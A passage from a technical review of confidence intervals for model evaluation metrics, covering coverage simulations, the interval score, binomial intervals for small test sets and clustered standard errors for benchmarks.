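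Applying every method to the same simulated test sets makes comparisons more precise, because an unusual draw affects all the methods together. Suppose two methods each have about 95% coverage, and on 3% of 10,000 test sets only one method's interval contains the true value. The difference between their coverages then has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.31 if each method had its own 10,000 test sets.

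For the bootstrap, the number of test sets, R, is separate from the number of resamples drawn from each, B. A simulation with 10,000 test sets and 9,999 resamples of each evaluates the metric about 100 million times. André and colleagues report that this typically takes a few hours on one processor core, and up to 50 hours for the slowest metrics. That is short enough for a tester with an unusual metric to check a method's coverage before relying on it.

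### An exact calculation for the Wald interval

Accuracy doesn't need simulation. On n test cases there are only n + 1 possible numbers of correct answers, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each. The coverage is the total probability of the outcomes whose interval contains the true accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 and 20 test cases, the Wald intervals are:

| Correct answers | Probability | Wald interval | Contains 0.95? |
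|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% | 1.000 to 1.000 | No |
| 19 | 37.7% | 0.854 to 1.046 | Yes |
| 18 | 18.9% | 0.769 to 1.031 | Yes |
| 17 | 6.0% | 0.694 to 1.006 | Yes |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0.625 to 0.975 | Yes |
| 15 or fewer | 0.3% | Upper limit 0.940 or less | No |

The four outcomes whose intervals contain the true value have a total probability of 63.9%, so this "95%" interval misses more than a third of the time. Nearly all the misses occur when the model gets all 20 cases right, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1.

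Coverage doesn't always improve with more data. For the same model, the Wald interval covers the true score of 0.95 92% of the time with 50 cases but only 88% with 100. One error in 50 cases gives an interval that starts at 0.941 and includes the true score, while two errors in 100 give one that starts at 0.953 and misses it. A study that used only n = 50 would make the Wald interval look better than it is, so a good study varies both n and the true score.

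### Reading coverage and length together

Undercoverage means that the intervals contain the true score less often than the nominal 95%. They may be too short or centred in the wrong place. To tell these apart, *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* uses the variability ratio, which is the average estimated standard error divided by the actual standard deviation of the estimates. For the model with 20 test cases, the ratio is 0.76, so the Wald intervals are too short on average.

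However, the average length explains only part of the low coverage. The mean length of these intervals is 0.146, and if every interval had exactly that length, centred on the observed accuracy, coverage would be 92% instead of 64%. The Wald interval is shortest when the observed accuracy is too high, which is when a long interval is most needed. The misses on each side show this, since 35.8% of the intervals lie entirely above the true accuracy and only 0.3% lie entirely below it.

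Overcoverage usually means that the intervals are longer than necessary. André and colleagues point out that this isn't so when the score never varies between samples. A spam filter that never flags anything has a recall of 0 in every test set and in the population, so every bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0 and coverage is 100%. A filter that flags one spam message in a thousand would produce the same interval on most small test sets, but that interval would exclude its true recall of 0.001.

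The average length can also hide very long intervals. Justus and colleagues compared five bootstrap methods on samples of 10, 20 and 100 from distributions whose mean and standard deviation were fixed at 5 but mostly not given to the methods. The studentized interval had the best coverage, but its average length was more than twice that of any other method. It produced 104 of the 105 intervals longer than 100. They simulated only 100 samples per scenario, so the coverage in any single scenario is imprecise, but the difference in length is too large to be noise.

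### The interval score

The interval score combines length and misses in one number, and lower values are better. For an interval from L to U with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

S = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from θ to the interval),

where the distance is L − θ if the true score is below the interval, θ − U if it is above, and 0 if it is inside. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40. The interval for the spam filter's accuracy is 0.083 long, so it scores 0.083 if it contains the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 0.01 below the lower limit, the penalty is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 and the score is 0.483.

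The factor 2/α, which is 40 for a 95% interval, makes the nominal coverage the best target. Raising every upper limit by a tiny amount ε adds ε to every length, but it reduces the penalty by 40ε whenever the true score is above the interval. The two effects balance when the true score is above the interval in 1 out of 40 samples, or 2.5%. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the average interval score is best when 2.5% of the intervals miss on each side.

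In the example with 20 test cases, the Wald interval has an average length of 0.146 and an average penalty of 0.719, for a score of 0.86. A tester who always reported "0.6 to 1" without looking at the data would score 0.40 on the same population. That interval would score very badly for a model with a true accuracy of 0.3, which is another reason to average over many true accuracies.

Arawjo used the interval score to compare interval methods for pass rates on small language-model evaluations. The simulations covered 12 true pass rates between 0.02 and 0.98. The section on small test sets explains Wilson and Clopper–Pearson, two alternative interval formulas for proportions.

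| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average length | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 | 0.260 | 0.441 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.183 | 0.252 | 0.436 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 | 0.035 | 0.244 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 | 0.018 | 0.248 |

The Wald and percentile intervals are the shortest but have the worst scores, because their misses are frequent and often large. The Clopper–Pearson interval overcovers and is 10% longer than the Wilson interval, so a tester who used it would need about 21% more cases to get the same length. Its score is still almost as good as Wilson's, because its penalty for misses is smaller.

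A method can have a good average score and still do badly in one scenario, so Arawjo also reports each method's lowest coverage in any scenario. This changed one recommendation. For the difference between two models' pass rates, the method with the best interval score had only 80% coverage in its worst scenario. Arawjo instead chose a method whose score was slightly worse but whose coverage never fell below 90%.

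Simulation error tends to make the worst of many results look worse than it should. Arawjo simulated 300 samples per scenario for these paired comparisons, so each coverage estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points. Across 500 scenarios, even a method with exactly 95% coverage would probably have one result near 91%. Simulation error is far too small to explain a result of 80%, but it could account for much of the gap between 91% and 95%.

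Justus and colleagues combine the two measures differently, dividing the coverage C by √(1 + L), where L is the median length. This indicator has no term for the nominal level, and it depends on the units of measurement. For example, a method with 95% coverage and a length of 2 scores 0.55, while one with 80% coverage and a length of 1 scores 0.57 and ranks higher. If the researcher switches to a unit ten times as large, the lengths become 0.2 and 0.1, the scores become 0.87 and 0.76, and the 95% method ranks higher. Justus and colleagues also added the square root after looking at the simulation results. The interval score avoids the problem with units because the length and the penalty scale together.

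### Where the true score comes from

Every coverage study needs a population with a known score, and researchers get one in three main ways.

**Parametric models.** The researcher draws scores from a named distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, whose true mean can be calculated from its formula. Justus and colleagues did this with five distributions. Real scores may not follow any of these distributions, however. André and colleagues tested 11 families of distributions on real segmentation scores. For Dice scores, the tests rejected the normal distribution in 54% of cases and the beta distribution in 60%. Only the log-normal distribution fitted reasonably well, and only for two distance metrics.

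This objection doesn't apply to accuracy on independent cases. Each answer is right or wrong, so the number of correct answers must be binomial, and the researcher only needs to choose realistic values for the true accuracy. The same holds for F1, except that the counts in the four cells of the confusion matrix are multinomial.

To build a population from real results, the researcher takes a real model's scores on a test set and replaces each score with a small hump of probability around it. The sum of the humps, known as a kernel density estimate, becomes the population. Its shape is more realistic than a textbook distribution's, but it depends on the original test set. If a model fails badly on one patient in 500 and the test set has 60 patients, the smoothed population will probably contain no such failure. André and colleagues acknowledge that they measured coverage against a substitute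 for the real population. They repeated the study with three other smoothing settings and got very similar results, so the choice of smoothing seems unimportant, though changing it can't restore cases that the original test sets lacked.

Researchers can check coverage and interval length by treating a model's score on a whole large benchmark as the truth and drawing small subsets of its items. Arawjo did this with 15 pairs of models and benchmarks from a public collection, and with six other models on nine benchmarks. This method doesn't require assuming a distribution, but Arawjo concedes that the full benchmark score may imperfectly reflect the model's underlying performance.

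Subsets can also make coverage look too high. If the researcher draws 100 of 1,000 items without replacement, the subset's score varies about 5% less than a score on 100 new items, and an ordinary 95% interval covers the benchmark score about 96% of the time. This may be why all ten methods had 96% to 98% coverage for continuous scores at 100 items in Arawjo's benchmark data, including several that undercovered in the parametric simulations.

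The choice of population can change the result more than the choice of method. The percentile bootstrap's average coverage for pass rates was 82.5% in Arawjo's parametric simulations and 91.0% on the real benchmarks. Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates were within 0.1 of 0 or 1, where the method does worst. An average coverage is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the scenarios it includes.

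### The medical-imaging study

André and colleagues carried out the largest of these studies, using smoothed real results as the truth. They used 12 segmentation tasks and 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models for each group, for a total of 456 combinations of model and task. The images included brain scans, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They smoothed the per-image scores for segmentation, while for classification they smoothed the models' raw outputs and recomputed the metrics from those.

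The study used 10,000 samples from each smoothed population at each of nine sample sizes from 10 to 250. With that many samples, the 95% margin of error for coverage is below one percentage point even if coverage is only 50%. For a method with coverage near 95%, 1,825 samples would be enough to achieve a margin of one point. For some classification metrics, the study also used samples of up to 5,000 cases, but with 3,500 repetitions to save time. All the simulations together took about 250,000 hours of processor time.

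The percentile bootstrap was the most robust method across metrics and sample sizes. BCa often had better coverage for means, especially with small samples and skewed scores, but it failed for medians. The basic bootstrap was usually the worst. For the metrics that André and colleagues examined in detail, its intervals were shifted by an average of 0.003 relative to percentile intervals, which reduced coverage by about two percentage points. Some textbook formulas did better than any bootstrap on very small samples, but this advantage had mostly disappeared by 50 cases.

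Arawjo, by contrast, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The two studies' measurements are similar. With 50 cases, the percentile bootstrap covered the true value 93.6% of the time for pass rates on Arawjo's real benchmarks and about 94% for accuracy in the imaging study. The recommendations differ because Arawjo wants coverage slightly above 95%, while André and colleagues recommend a method if its typical coverage is at least 92% and its coverage in nearly all cases is at least 90%.

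Metrics with skewed scores needed larger samples to reach good coverage. André and colleagues fitted the curve 0.95 + β/n to the coverage of each combination, so that β measures how slowly coverage approaches 95%. The correlation between skewness and this measure was 0.69 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.78). Coverage approached 95% most slowly for metrics that average the distance between the predicted and true outlines. Distances have no upper limit, so a few very bad segmentations can produce a long tail. A Dice score can't fall below 0, which limits its skew for a given mean and spread.

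**Macro and micro averaging.** Accuracy is micro-averaged recall, computed on all the cases pooled. Balanced accuracy is macro-averaged recall, the mean of the recall for each class. Intervals for accuracy needed about 50 cases to reach 94% coverage, and those for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. Coverage was also better for the micro-averaged versions of the other metrics than for the macro-averaged ones.

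Small classes probably explain this better than the larger effective sample that André and colleagues propose. A macro average counts small classes as much as large ones, even though their recall is estimated from very few cases. André and colleagues argue that pooling enlarges the effective sample because n images and d classes give n × d pairs. I.i.d. pairs would help, but the d pairs from one image all depend on the same prediction. A larger effective sample should also make micro-averaged intervals shorter, and the study found no consistent difference in length.

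For accuracy with 50 test cases, the 15 combinations with far worse coverage than the rest all came from imbalanced datasets. The worst seven, with coverage between 57% and 69%, came from a skin-lesion task in which 98% of the images belong to one class. A model that always chose the common class would be right 98.2% of the time there. About 41% of its samples of 50 would contain no errors, and for those samples the percentile and Wald intervals would both shrink to the single point 1.

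The other eight models had accuracies of either 0.88 or at most 0.19, and their coverage was between 89% and 92%. Scores near 0 or 1 therefore explain the failures for accuracy at least as well as imbalance does. Imbalance affects balanced accuracy more directly. A sample of 50 from the skin-lesion task contains one image of the rare class on average, so the recall for that class is computed from a few images at most. Coverage for one model on this task was only 8%.

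For segmentation, the failures came from outliers. If a small sample contains none of the badly segmented images, the mean looks too good and the interval is too short.

**Sample sizes.** The number of cases needed depends on whether the goal is good coverage or a short interval. These are typical figures for the percentile bootstrap:

| Metric | Cases for 92.5% coverage | Cases for a length of 0.05 |
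|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice score | about 25 | about 250 |
| AUC | about 25 | more than 1,000 |
| Balanced accuracy | about 50 | about 1,000 |

With 25 cases, an interval for AUC can have nearly the right coverage and still be too long to be useful. The number of cases needed also varies a lot between models. A quarter of the segmentation combinations needed fewer than 50 cases to reach an interval length of 0.05.

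Classification generally needs more cases than segmentation because right-or-wrong results vary more than Dice scores. The median standard deviation of the Dice scores was 0.22, compared with 0.4 for the right-or-wrong results of a model with 80% accuracy. By the usual formula, that model needs about 246 cases for an interval of length 0.1, close to the 250 that André and colleagues found for classification.

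The study tested only bootstrap intervals for F1 and AUC, so it can't show whether methods based on influence functions, such as the delta method or DeLong's variance, would have done better. It also assumed independent images, although many medical datasets contain several images of the same patient.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Unlike the methods so far, concentration inequalities give intervals with at least 95% coverage at every n, whatever the distribution, provided that the cases are independent and their scores have known limits. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the sample mean differs from the true mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for t gives the interval

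mean ± √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)), or mean ± 1.358/√n.

For the spam filter's accuracy on 200 messages, the Hoeffding interval is 0.804 to 0.996, which is 2.3 times as long as the Wald interval. The formula doesn't use the scores' variation, so it has to allow for the worst case. For Dice scores with the median standard deviation of 0.22, André and colleagues calculate that Hoeffding intervals are about three times as long as ordinary ones. Matching the ordinary length would take about ten times as many images.

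The empirical Bernstein interval uses the sample standard deviation s:

mean ± [s√(2 ln(4/0.05)/n) + 7 ln(4/0.05)/(3(n − 1))].

The last term accounts for the uncertainty in s and is large for small n. For the 200 spam messages, this interval is even longer than Hoeffding's, 0.229 compared with 0.192. For typical Dice scores, it becomes shorter than Hoeffding's above about 200 images. It is still twice as long as an ordinary interval at 2,000 images, and it remains at least 1.5 times as long however many images the tester adds.

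A long interval can be better than an ordinary one when the ordinary one misses the true value too often. In the example with a true accuracy of 0.95 and 20 test cases, Hoeffding's interval misses about three times in a million, while Wald's misses 36% of the time. Hoeffding's interval is 0.61 long, but its interval score, also 0.61, is better than Wald's 0.86.

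## Small test sets, rare classes and scores near 0 or 1

Suppose a company tries a customer-service agent on 50 randomly chosen requests, and the agent handles all 50 correctly. The estimated success rate is 1. The bootstrap and the influence-function formula both give a 95% interval from 1 to 1, and they would give the same interval after 5 or 5,000 requests, if all were handled correctly. Yet an agent that fails on 2% of requests would handle all 50 correctly 36% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that the agent never fails. Two standard intervals for proportions, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson, both have a lower limit of 0.929.

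### Why the bootstrap and influence functions fail here

When all 50 observed cases are successes, every bootstrap resample contains 50 successes and every replicate equals 1, so the percentile interval has zero width. Drawing more resamples doesn't help. More elaborate bootstrap intervals don't help either, because the studentized interval and the acceleration formula in BCa both divide zero by zero.

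If an agent succeeds on all 50 test requests, its observed success rate is 1, and each success has an influence of 1 − 1 = 0 in the influence-function formula. A failure would have an influence of 0 − 1 = −1, but the sample contains no failures, so the squared influences add up to zero and the estimated variance is zero. If the agent's real success rate is 0.98, the true standard error with 50 requests is 0.020. The formula fails because the estimated variance is far from the true one, even though the metric is a simple average.

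The same thing happens to F1 when a classifier makes no errors. The problem is milder, but still present, with only a few failures. With 49 successes in 50 trials, the Wald interval starts at 0.941 and the Wilson interval at 0.895.

A method needs information besides the sample to allow for failures that the sample doesn't contain. For right-or-wrong scores, the binomial distribution provides it, because any candidate success rate p implies a known probability of getting 50 out of 50 right.

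### Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson

The Wilson interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is the one that p itself implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The Wald interval has p̂ under the square root instead, which is why it collapses when p̂ = 1. In the Wilson condition, setting p̂ = 1, squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives p ≥ n/(n + 1.96²). For n = 50, this is 50/53.84 = 0.929. For other scores, the limits are the two solutions of a quadratic equation. Writing z for 1.96, they are

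(np̂ + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)/(n + z²).

The interval is centred on the score the tester would get after adding z² (about 3.84) imaginary cases, half of them successes. This pulls the interval towards 0.5, strongly for small n and hardly at all for large n. The limits always stay between 0 and 1.

Agresti and Coull simplified this in 1998 by adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the Wald formula. The agent's 50 out of 50 becomes 52 out of 54, which gives an interval of 0.913 to 1.013, and the tester cuts the upper limit off at 1.

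The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the success probability p at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the p at which a result at least as bad has that chance. For 50 successes in 50, the lower limit solves p⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.929, and the upper limit is 1. Coverage is at least 95% for every p and every sample size n. It is usually higher because the number of successes must be a whole number, which normally keeps the chance of a miss on each side below 2.5%.

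| Result | Wald | Wilson | Agresti–Coull | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 1.000 to 1.000 | 0.929 to 1.000 | 0.913 to 1.013 | 0.929 to 1.000 |
| 32 of 40 (the spam filter's recall) | 0.676 to 0.924 | 0.652 to 0.895 | 0.649 to 0.897 | 0.644 to 0.909 |
| 180 of 200 (its accuracy) | 0.858 to 0.942 | 0.851 to 0.934 | 0.850 to 0.935 | 0.850 to 0.938 |

A company that only wants to know how bad the agent might be can put the whole 5% into the lower limit. It then solves p⁵⁰ = 0.05 and gets 0.942. The same calculation gives the "rule of three", which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure.

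For a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 and 20 test cases, the Wald interval's exact coverage is 63.9%. The Wilson interval covers 92.5% of the time, and the other two intervals cover 98.4%. Wilson coverage is lower than that of the other two only because of samples with 17 correct answers, where the Wilson interval ends at 0.948, just below the true accuracy. Wilson coverage is close to 95% on average over many values of the true accuracy, but it can fall below 95% for a particular value.

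Anglin simulated these intervals for independent cases, with true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95 and sample sizes from 10 to 250. With a true proportion of 0.95 and 20 cases, the Wald and percentile intervals both covered about 66% of the time (slightly above the exact Wald figure, presumably because of simulation error). With 10 cases, coverage fell to 40.1% for Wald and 38.1% for percentile. Even for proportions between 0.5 and 0.7, Wald coverage was often around 92.5% with fewer than 50 cases. The BCa interval did better than the percentile interval but was still unreliable below about 75 cases when the true proportion was 0.95.

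The lowest Wilson coverage was about 89%, with 11 cases and a true proportion of 0.95. Agresti–Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%. Anglin recommends Agresti–Coull because it is simple and slightly conservative, but considers all three reasonable. The table above supports that, since switching among the three moves a limit by at most 0.016, while using Wald on the 50 successes moves the lower limit by at least 0.07.

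### Recall depends on the number of positives

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 scans, five of which show a tumour, and detects all five. Only those five scans count towards recall, so n is 5 in the formulas above. The Wilson interval runs from 0.57 to 1 and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.48 to 1, so the model might miss nearly half of all tumours.

Anglin calculates how many cases are needed for an Agresti–Coull interval to extend no more than 0.05 on either side of its centre. A recall of 0.8 requires 245 positives, 0.9 requires 145, and 0.95 requires 93. Finding 145 positives means labelling about 1,450 texts if one in ten is positive, and about 14,500 if one in a hundred is.

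A team can save labelling by deliberately collecting extra positives. This works for recall but not for precision or F1, and only if the team finds the positives without the model's help. If the team searches only texts that the model flagged, it will never find the positives that the model missed.

Reporting results by subgroup causes the same shortage. A recall figure for one age group or dialect may be based on a handful of positives even if the overall figure is based on hundreds.

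### The pseudo-count bootstrap for F1

The three binomial intervals don't apply to F1, so Anglin proposes adding imaginary cases, as the Agresti–Coull interval does. The tester adds one true positive, one false positive, one false negative and one true negative to the test set, draws resamples of n + 4 cases from the enlarged set, and takes the percentile interval as usual. For a proportion, the tester adds one success and one failure.

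In the zero-failure example, the enlarged set has 51 successes and one failure. A resample of 52 contains that failure once on average, and sometimes three times, so the interval is 0.942 to 1 instead of a single point. The lower limit is less cautious than Wilson's 0.929. An agent with a true success rate of 0.942 would pass all 50 trials about 5% of the time, twice the intended 2.5%.

To test the method on F1, Anglin simulated classifiers with true precision and recall between 0.5 and 0.95, in populations where 10% of texts are positive. Each condition had 1,000 samples, with 30 to 500 texts per sample. The ordinary percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts, and its coverage was often below 95% with 100 to 300. The pseudo-count interval had about 95% coverage or more in almost all conditions.

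The percentile interval fails in large part because errors are rare. If precision and recall are both 0.9 and 10% of texts are positive, only 2% of texts are misclassified. A sample of 30 texts then contains no errors more than half the time, and a sample of 100 contains none 13% of the time. When a sample has no errors and at least one positive, F1 is 1 and the percentile interval has zero length.

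The pseudo-count method, though, biases every estimate towards 0.5, because that is the F1 given by one imaginary case in each cell. With 30 texts and three positives, nearly half the cases that F1 counts are imaginary. All of the simulated classifiers had a true F1 of at least 0.5, so we don't know from these results whether coverage holds for a poor classifier, whose F1 the method would pull upwards.

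The number of added cases matters too. When Anglin added two successes and two failures to a proportion instead of one of each, coverage fell as low as 25% in some conditions with high true proportions and fewer than 50 cases, because the upper limit was too low. The same addition works well in the Agresti–Coull interval, which is symmetric and can extend past 1, whereas a percentile interval cannot extend past the highest resampled value.

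### The evalstats simulations

Arawjo's simulations also show how coverage for a single pass rate changes with the number of items, both on the 12 synthetic pass rates and on subsets of real benchmarks:

| Items | Percentile, synthetic | Percentile, real | Wilson, synthetic | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 90.9% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
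| 80 | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

At 15 items, most of the percentile interval's misses come from samples that are all passes or all failures. With these 12 pass rates, about 27% of samples are of this kind, and their zero-length intervals always miss the true pass rate. The total miss rate was 31%. At 100 items, only about 2% of samples are all passes or all failures, and most of the other misses come from samples with very few of the rarer outcome.

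The more sophisticated bootstrap methods did no better with 15 items. The BCa interval contained the true value 67.8% of the time, and the studentized interval 59.8%. Their faster theoretical convergence does not help when every item in the sample has the same outcome.

Comparing two models on the same items leads to a similar problem. If the models agree on all 50 items, getting the same ones right and the same ones wrong, every resample shows a difference of zero. In Arawjo's synthetic paired comparisons, the percentile interval's coverage rose from 62.9% at 15 items to 88.6% at 100. The Bonett–Price interval, which evalstats uses instead, had coverage of 99.2% and 96.7% at those sizes. It adds one imaginary item that only the first model passes and one that only the second passes, then applies a Wald formula for paired data. For two models that agree on all 50 items, the interval runs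 from −0.053 to 0.053.

For pass rates, Arawjo's advice against bootstrap intervals below 100 items is sound, since the Wilson interval is better and no harder to compute. But the cutoff of 100 is arbitrary. A model with a pass rate of 0.98 has a 13% chance of passing all of 100 items, so the percentile interval's coverage can't exceed 87%. For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, the percentile interval contained the true value 92.1% of the time with only 15 items. The number of items in the rarer category is a better guide than the total to whether the percentile interval is reliable.

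André and colleagues report much milder undercoverage for accuracy in medical imaging. With only 10 cases, median coverage was 91% for the percentile interval, 88% for BCa and close to 95% for Wilson, and they consider Wilson's advantage meaningful only below about 25 cases. These are medians over many imaging models, so they don't reflect the much lower coverage for the few models with accuracies close to 1. With 10 cases, the exact coverage of the percentile interval is 92% for a true accuracy of 0.75, 89% for 0.8 and 18% for 0.98. Studies of typical classifiers, such as this one, are therefore more relevant to a tester who expects a score near 0.8, while studies that include extreme pass rates, such as Arawjo's, are more relevant to one testing for rare failures.

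### Should small evaluations avoid the normal approximation?

Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators of language models should not base intervals on the central limit theorem when they have fewer than a few hundred items. They point out that specialized benchmarks are expensive to build and often small, and that large benchmarks often consist of small subtasks. On two real benchmarks, one with 20 tool-use tasks and one with 15 competition mathematics problems, some models' Wald intervals had zero width and others extended past 0 or 1.

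Their simulations drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the 95% Wald interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% on Arawjo's synthetic pass rates and 94.9% on Arawjo's real benchmarks, also with 100 items. A uniform distribution produces fewer extreme accuracies than Arawjo's synthetic set, which is consistent with the higher coverage in these simulations than on that set.

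For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior. With s successes and f failures, the credible interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. For 50 successes in 50, that is 0.930 to 0.9995. For F1, they put a uniform prior on the four cells of the confusion matrix, draw many sets of cell probabilities from the posterior, and compute F1 for each. Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap is closely related. Both methods add one to each cell, so the simulated cell probabilities have the same averages and nearly the same variances. Unlike the bootstrap's resampled counts, the posterior draws are continuous.

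The advice to avoid the central limit theorem is a little misleading, because the Wilson interval also relies on that theorem. Bowyer and colleagues derive the interval from a normal approximation to the binomial. Wilson works better than Wald mainly because it doesn't plug the observed score into the standard error. Replacing the normal multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from Student's t distribution, while keeping the Wald standard error, would still produce an interval of zero length for the customer-service agent.

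Part of the evidence for the Bayesian intervals also deserves less weight, because a 95% credible interval has 95% average coverage by construction when a simulation draws the true accuracies from the method's own prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the study with other distributions and with fixed accuracies. When the true accuracies clustered around one value, the credible intervals were wider than necessary on small test sets, but the excess width shrank quickly with more data. Arawjo's simulations are a more independent check. The uniform-prior interval had an average coverage of 94.9% on the synthetic pass rates, but only 81% in the worst scenario, compared with 90.8% for Wilson. For example, with 10 items and one failure, the credible interval ends at 0.977, so it covers a true pass rate of 0.98 only when all 10 items pass, which happens 82% of the time.

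Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal approximations are fine when their assumptions hold. But they argue that an evaluator can rarely tell in advance how many items are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large test sets. This is convincing for a single accuracy, where the Wilson interval takes one line of code, but less clear-cut for comparisons between models, where they recommend a Bayesian method that requires simulation.

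Arawjo agrees that Wald and bootstrap intervals are too short on small test sets but disagrees about what should replace them in paired comparisons. The Bonett–Price interval had slightly better worst-case coverage than their Bayesian paired method, 91.7% against 89.0%, and took about a hundredth of the time. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. A likely cause is that it uses 10,000 random draws from the prior. As the data accumulate, fewer of those draws fall near the plausible values, so the interval depends on a small number of them. More draws or a better sampling scheme should fix this, so the problem is more with the implementation than with Bayesian intervals.

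All of these methods treat the trials as independent. Buran and Čadek find in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations of language models often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially when the models work as agents. Suppose the company's 50 trials were 10 requests that the agent attempted five times each. If the five attempts at a request always succeeded or failed together, the company would have only 10 independent successes, and the lower Wilson limit would fall from 0.929 to 0.722.

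## Dependent test items, repeated runs and paired comparisons

A cluster is a set of test cases that share a source, such as repeated attempts at the same request, several questions about one passage, several scans of one patient or several messages from one spam campaign. A cluster counts as more or fewer independent cases depending on how closely its scores agree.

### The design effect

Suppose every score has variance σ², and any two scores in the same cluster of m items have correlation ρ. The sum of the m scores has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is

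mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + ρ(m − 1)].

Independent scores would give mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Anglin traces to Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters.

With five questions per passage and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.2 ≈ 1.48. For a model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.027. The 500 questions give the same precision as an effective sample size of 500/2.2 ≈ 227 independent questions.

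Even a weak correlation within clusters can widen the interval considerably when clusters are large. Anglin considers a researcher who can label 400 texts, with a true score of 0.9 and ρ = 0.1. The interval extends 0.043 on either side of its centre with ten texts from each of 40 people, and 0.093 with 50 texts from each of eight people. It is therefore better to recruit more people than to collect more texts from each.

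*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains each mathematics problem in several languages. The last column gives the correlation that the design-effect formula implies for clusters of average size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Standard error, clusters ignored | Clustered standard error | Implied ρ |
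|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | about 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | about 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | about 0.1 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The correlation this implies between questions on the same passage is probably a little too high, because passages with many questions count for more than the average cluster size suggests. Correcting for clustering makes little difference for RACE-H. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension benchmarks.

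The correction depends on how the tester sampled the items as well as on whether they resemble each other. Anglin also drew 1,200 texts at random from a simulated population of 120,000, without first choosing people. Unadjusted intervals had about 95% coverage even though some texts shared an author. Clustering widens the interval when the tester picks passages or people first and then takes several items from each.

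### Adding up influence within clusters

The influence-function method needs only one change. The tester adds up the influence values within each cluster, squares the totals, and then adds the squares:

SE = √(Σ over clusters of (sum of φ̂ in the cluster)²) / n.

For a model with 80% accuracy, a correct answer has influence 0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. If all five answers on a passage are right, their influences add up to 1, so the passage contributes 1² = 1 to the sum of squares, compared with 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 if the questions were independent. A passage with all five wrong contributes 16 instead of 3.2. A passage with four right and one wrong contributes nothing, because the influences cancel. Compared with treating the questions as independent, grouping them by passage therefore gives a larger standard error if the model tends to get whole passages right or wrong, and can give a smaller one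 if every passage has a similar mix of right and wrong answers.

This also corrects the standard error in the earlier example, where duplicating the spam messages lowered the standard error of F1 from 0.0517 to 0.0366. If each message and its copy form a cluster, every total doubles and its square quadruples, so the standard error is 0.0517 again.

Statisticians call the result a cluster-robust variance. They also call it a sandwich variance, because its matrix formula places the covariance of the cluster totals between two copies of another matrix. The tester doesn't have to estimate ρ, and clusters can differ in size. Hong and colleagues prove that the method works in large samples for smooth confusion-matrix metrics if the clusters are independent and none is too large. Dependence inside a cluster can take any form. If a patient has several visits with several scans each, the patient is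 the cluster. If an item shares a passage with some items and a question template with others, the groups cross, and the tester needs a multi-way version of the variance.

Hong and colleagues simulated 50 to 200 clusters with 100 to 300 cases each. When every pair of cases in a cluster was equally and strongly correlated, the sandwich intervals had 91% to 95% coverage, while intervals that ignored clustering had 17% to 45%. When the correlation faded with the distance between cases, as it might in measurements taken over time, the intervals that ignored clustering had 71% to 93% coverage.

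The approximation can be poor when there are few clusters, even with thousands of cases. In simulations with 25 clusters and around 5,000 cases per test set, the sandwich interval for F1 covered the true value only about 86% of the time when class sizes were unequal and cases were equally correlated.

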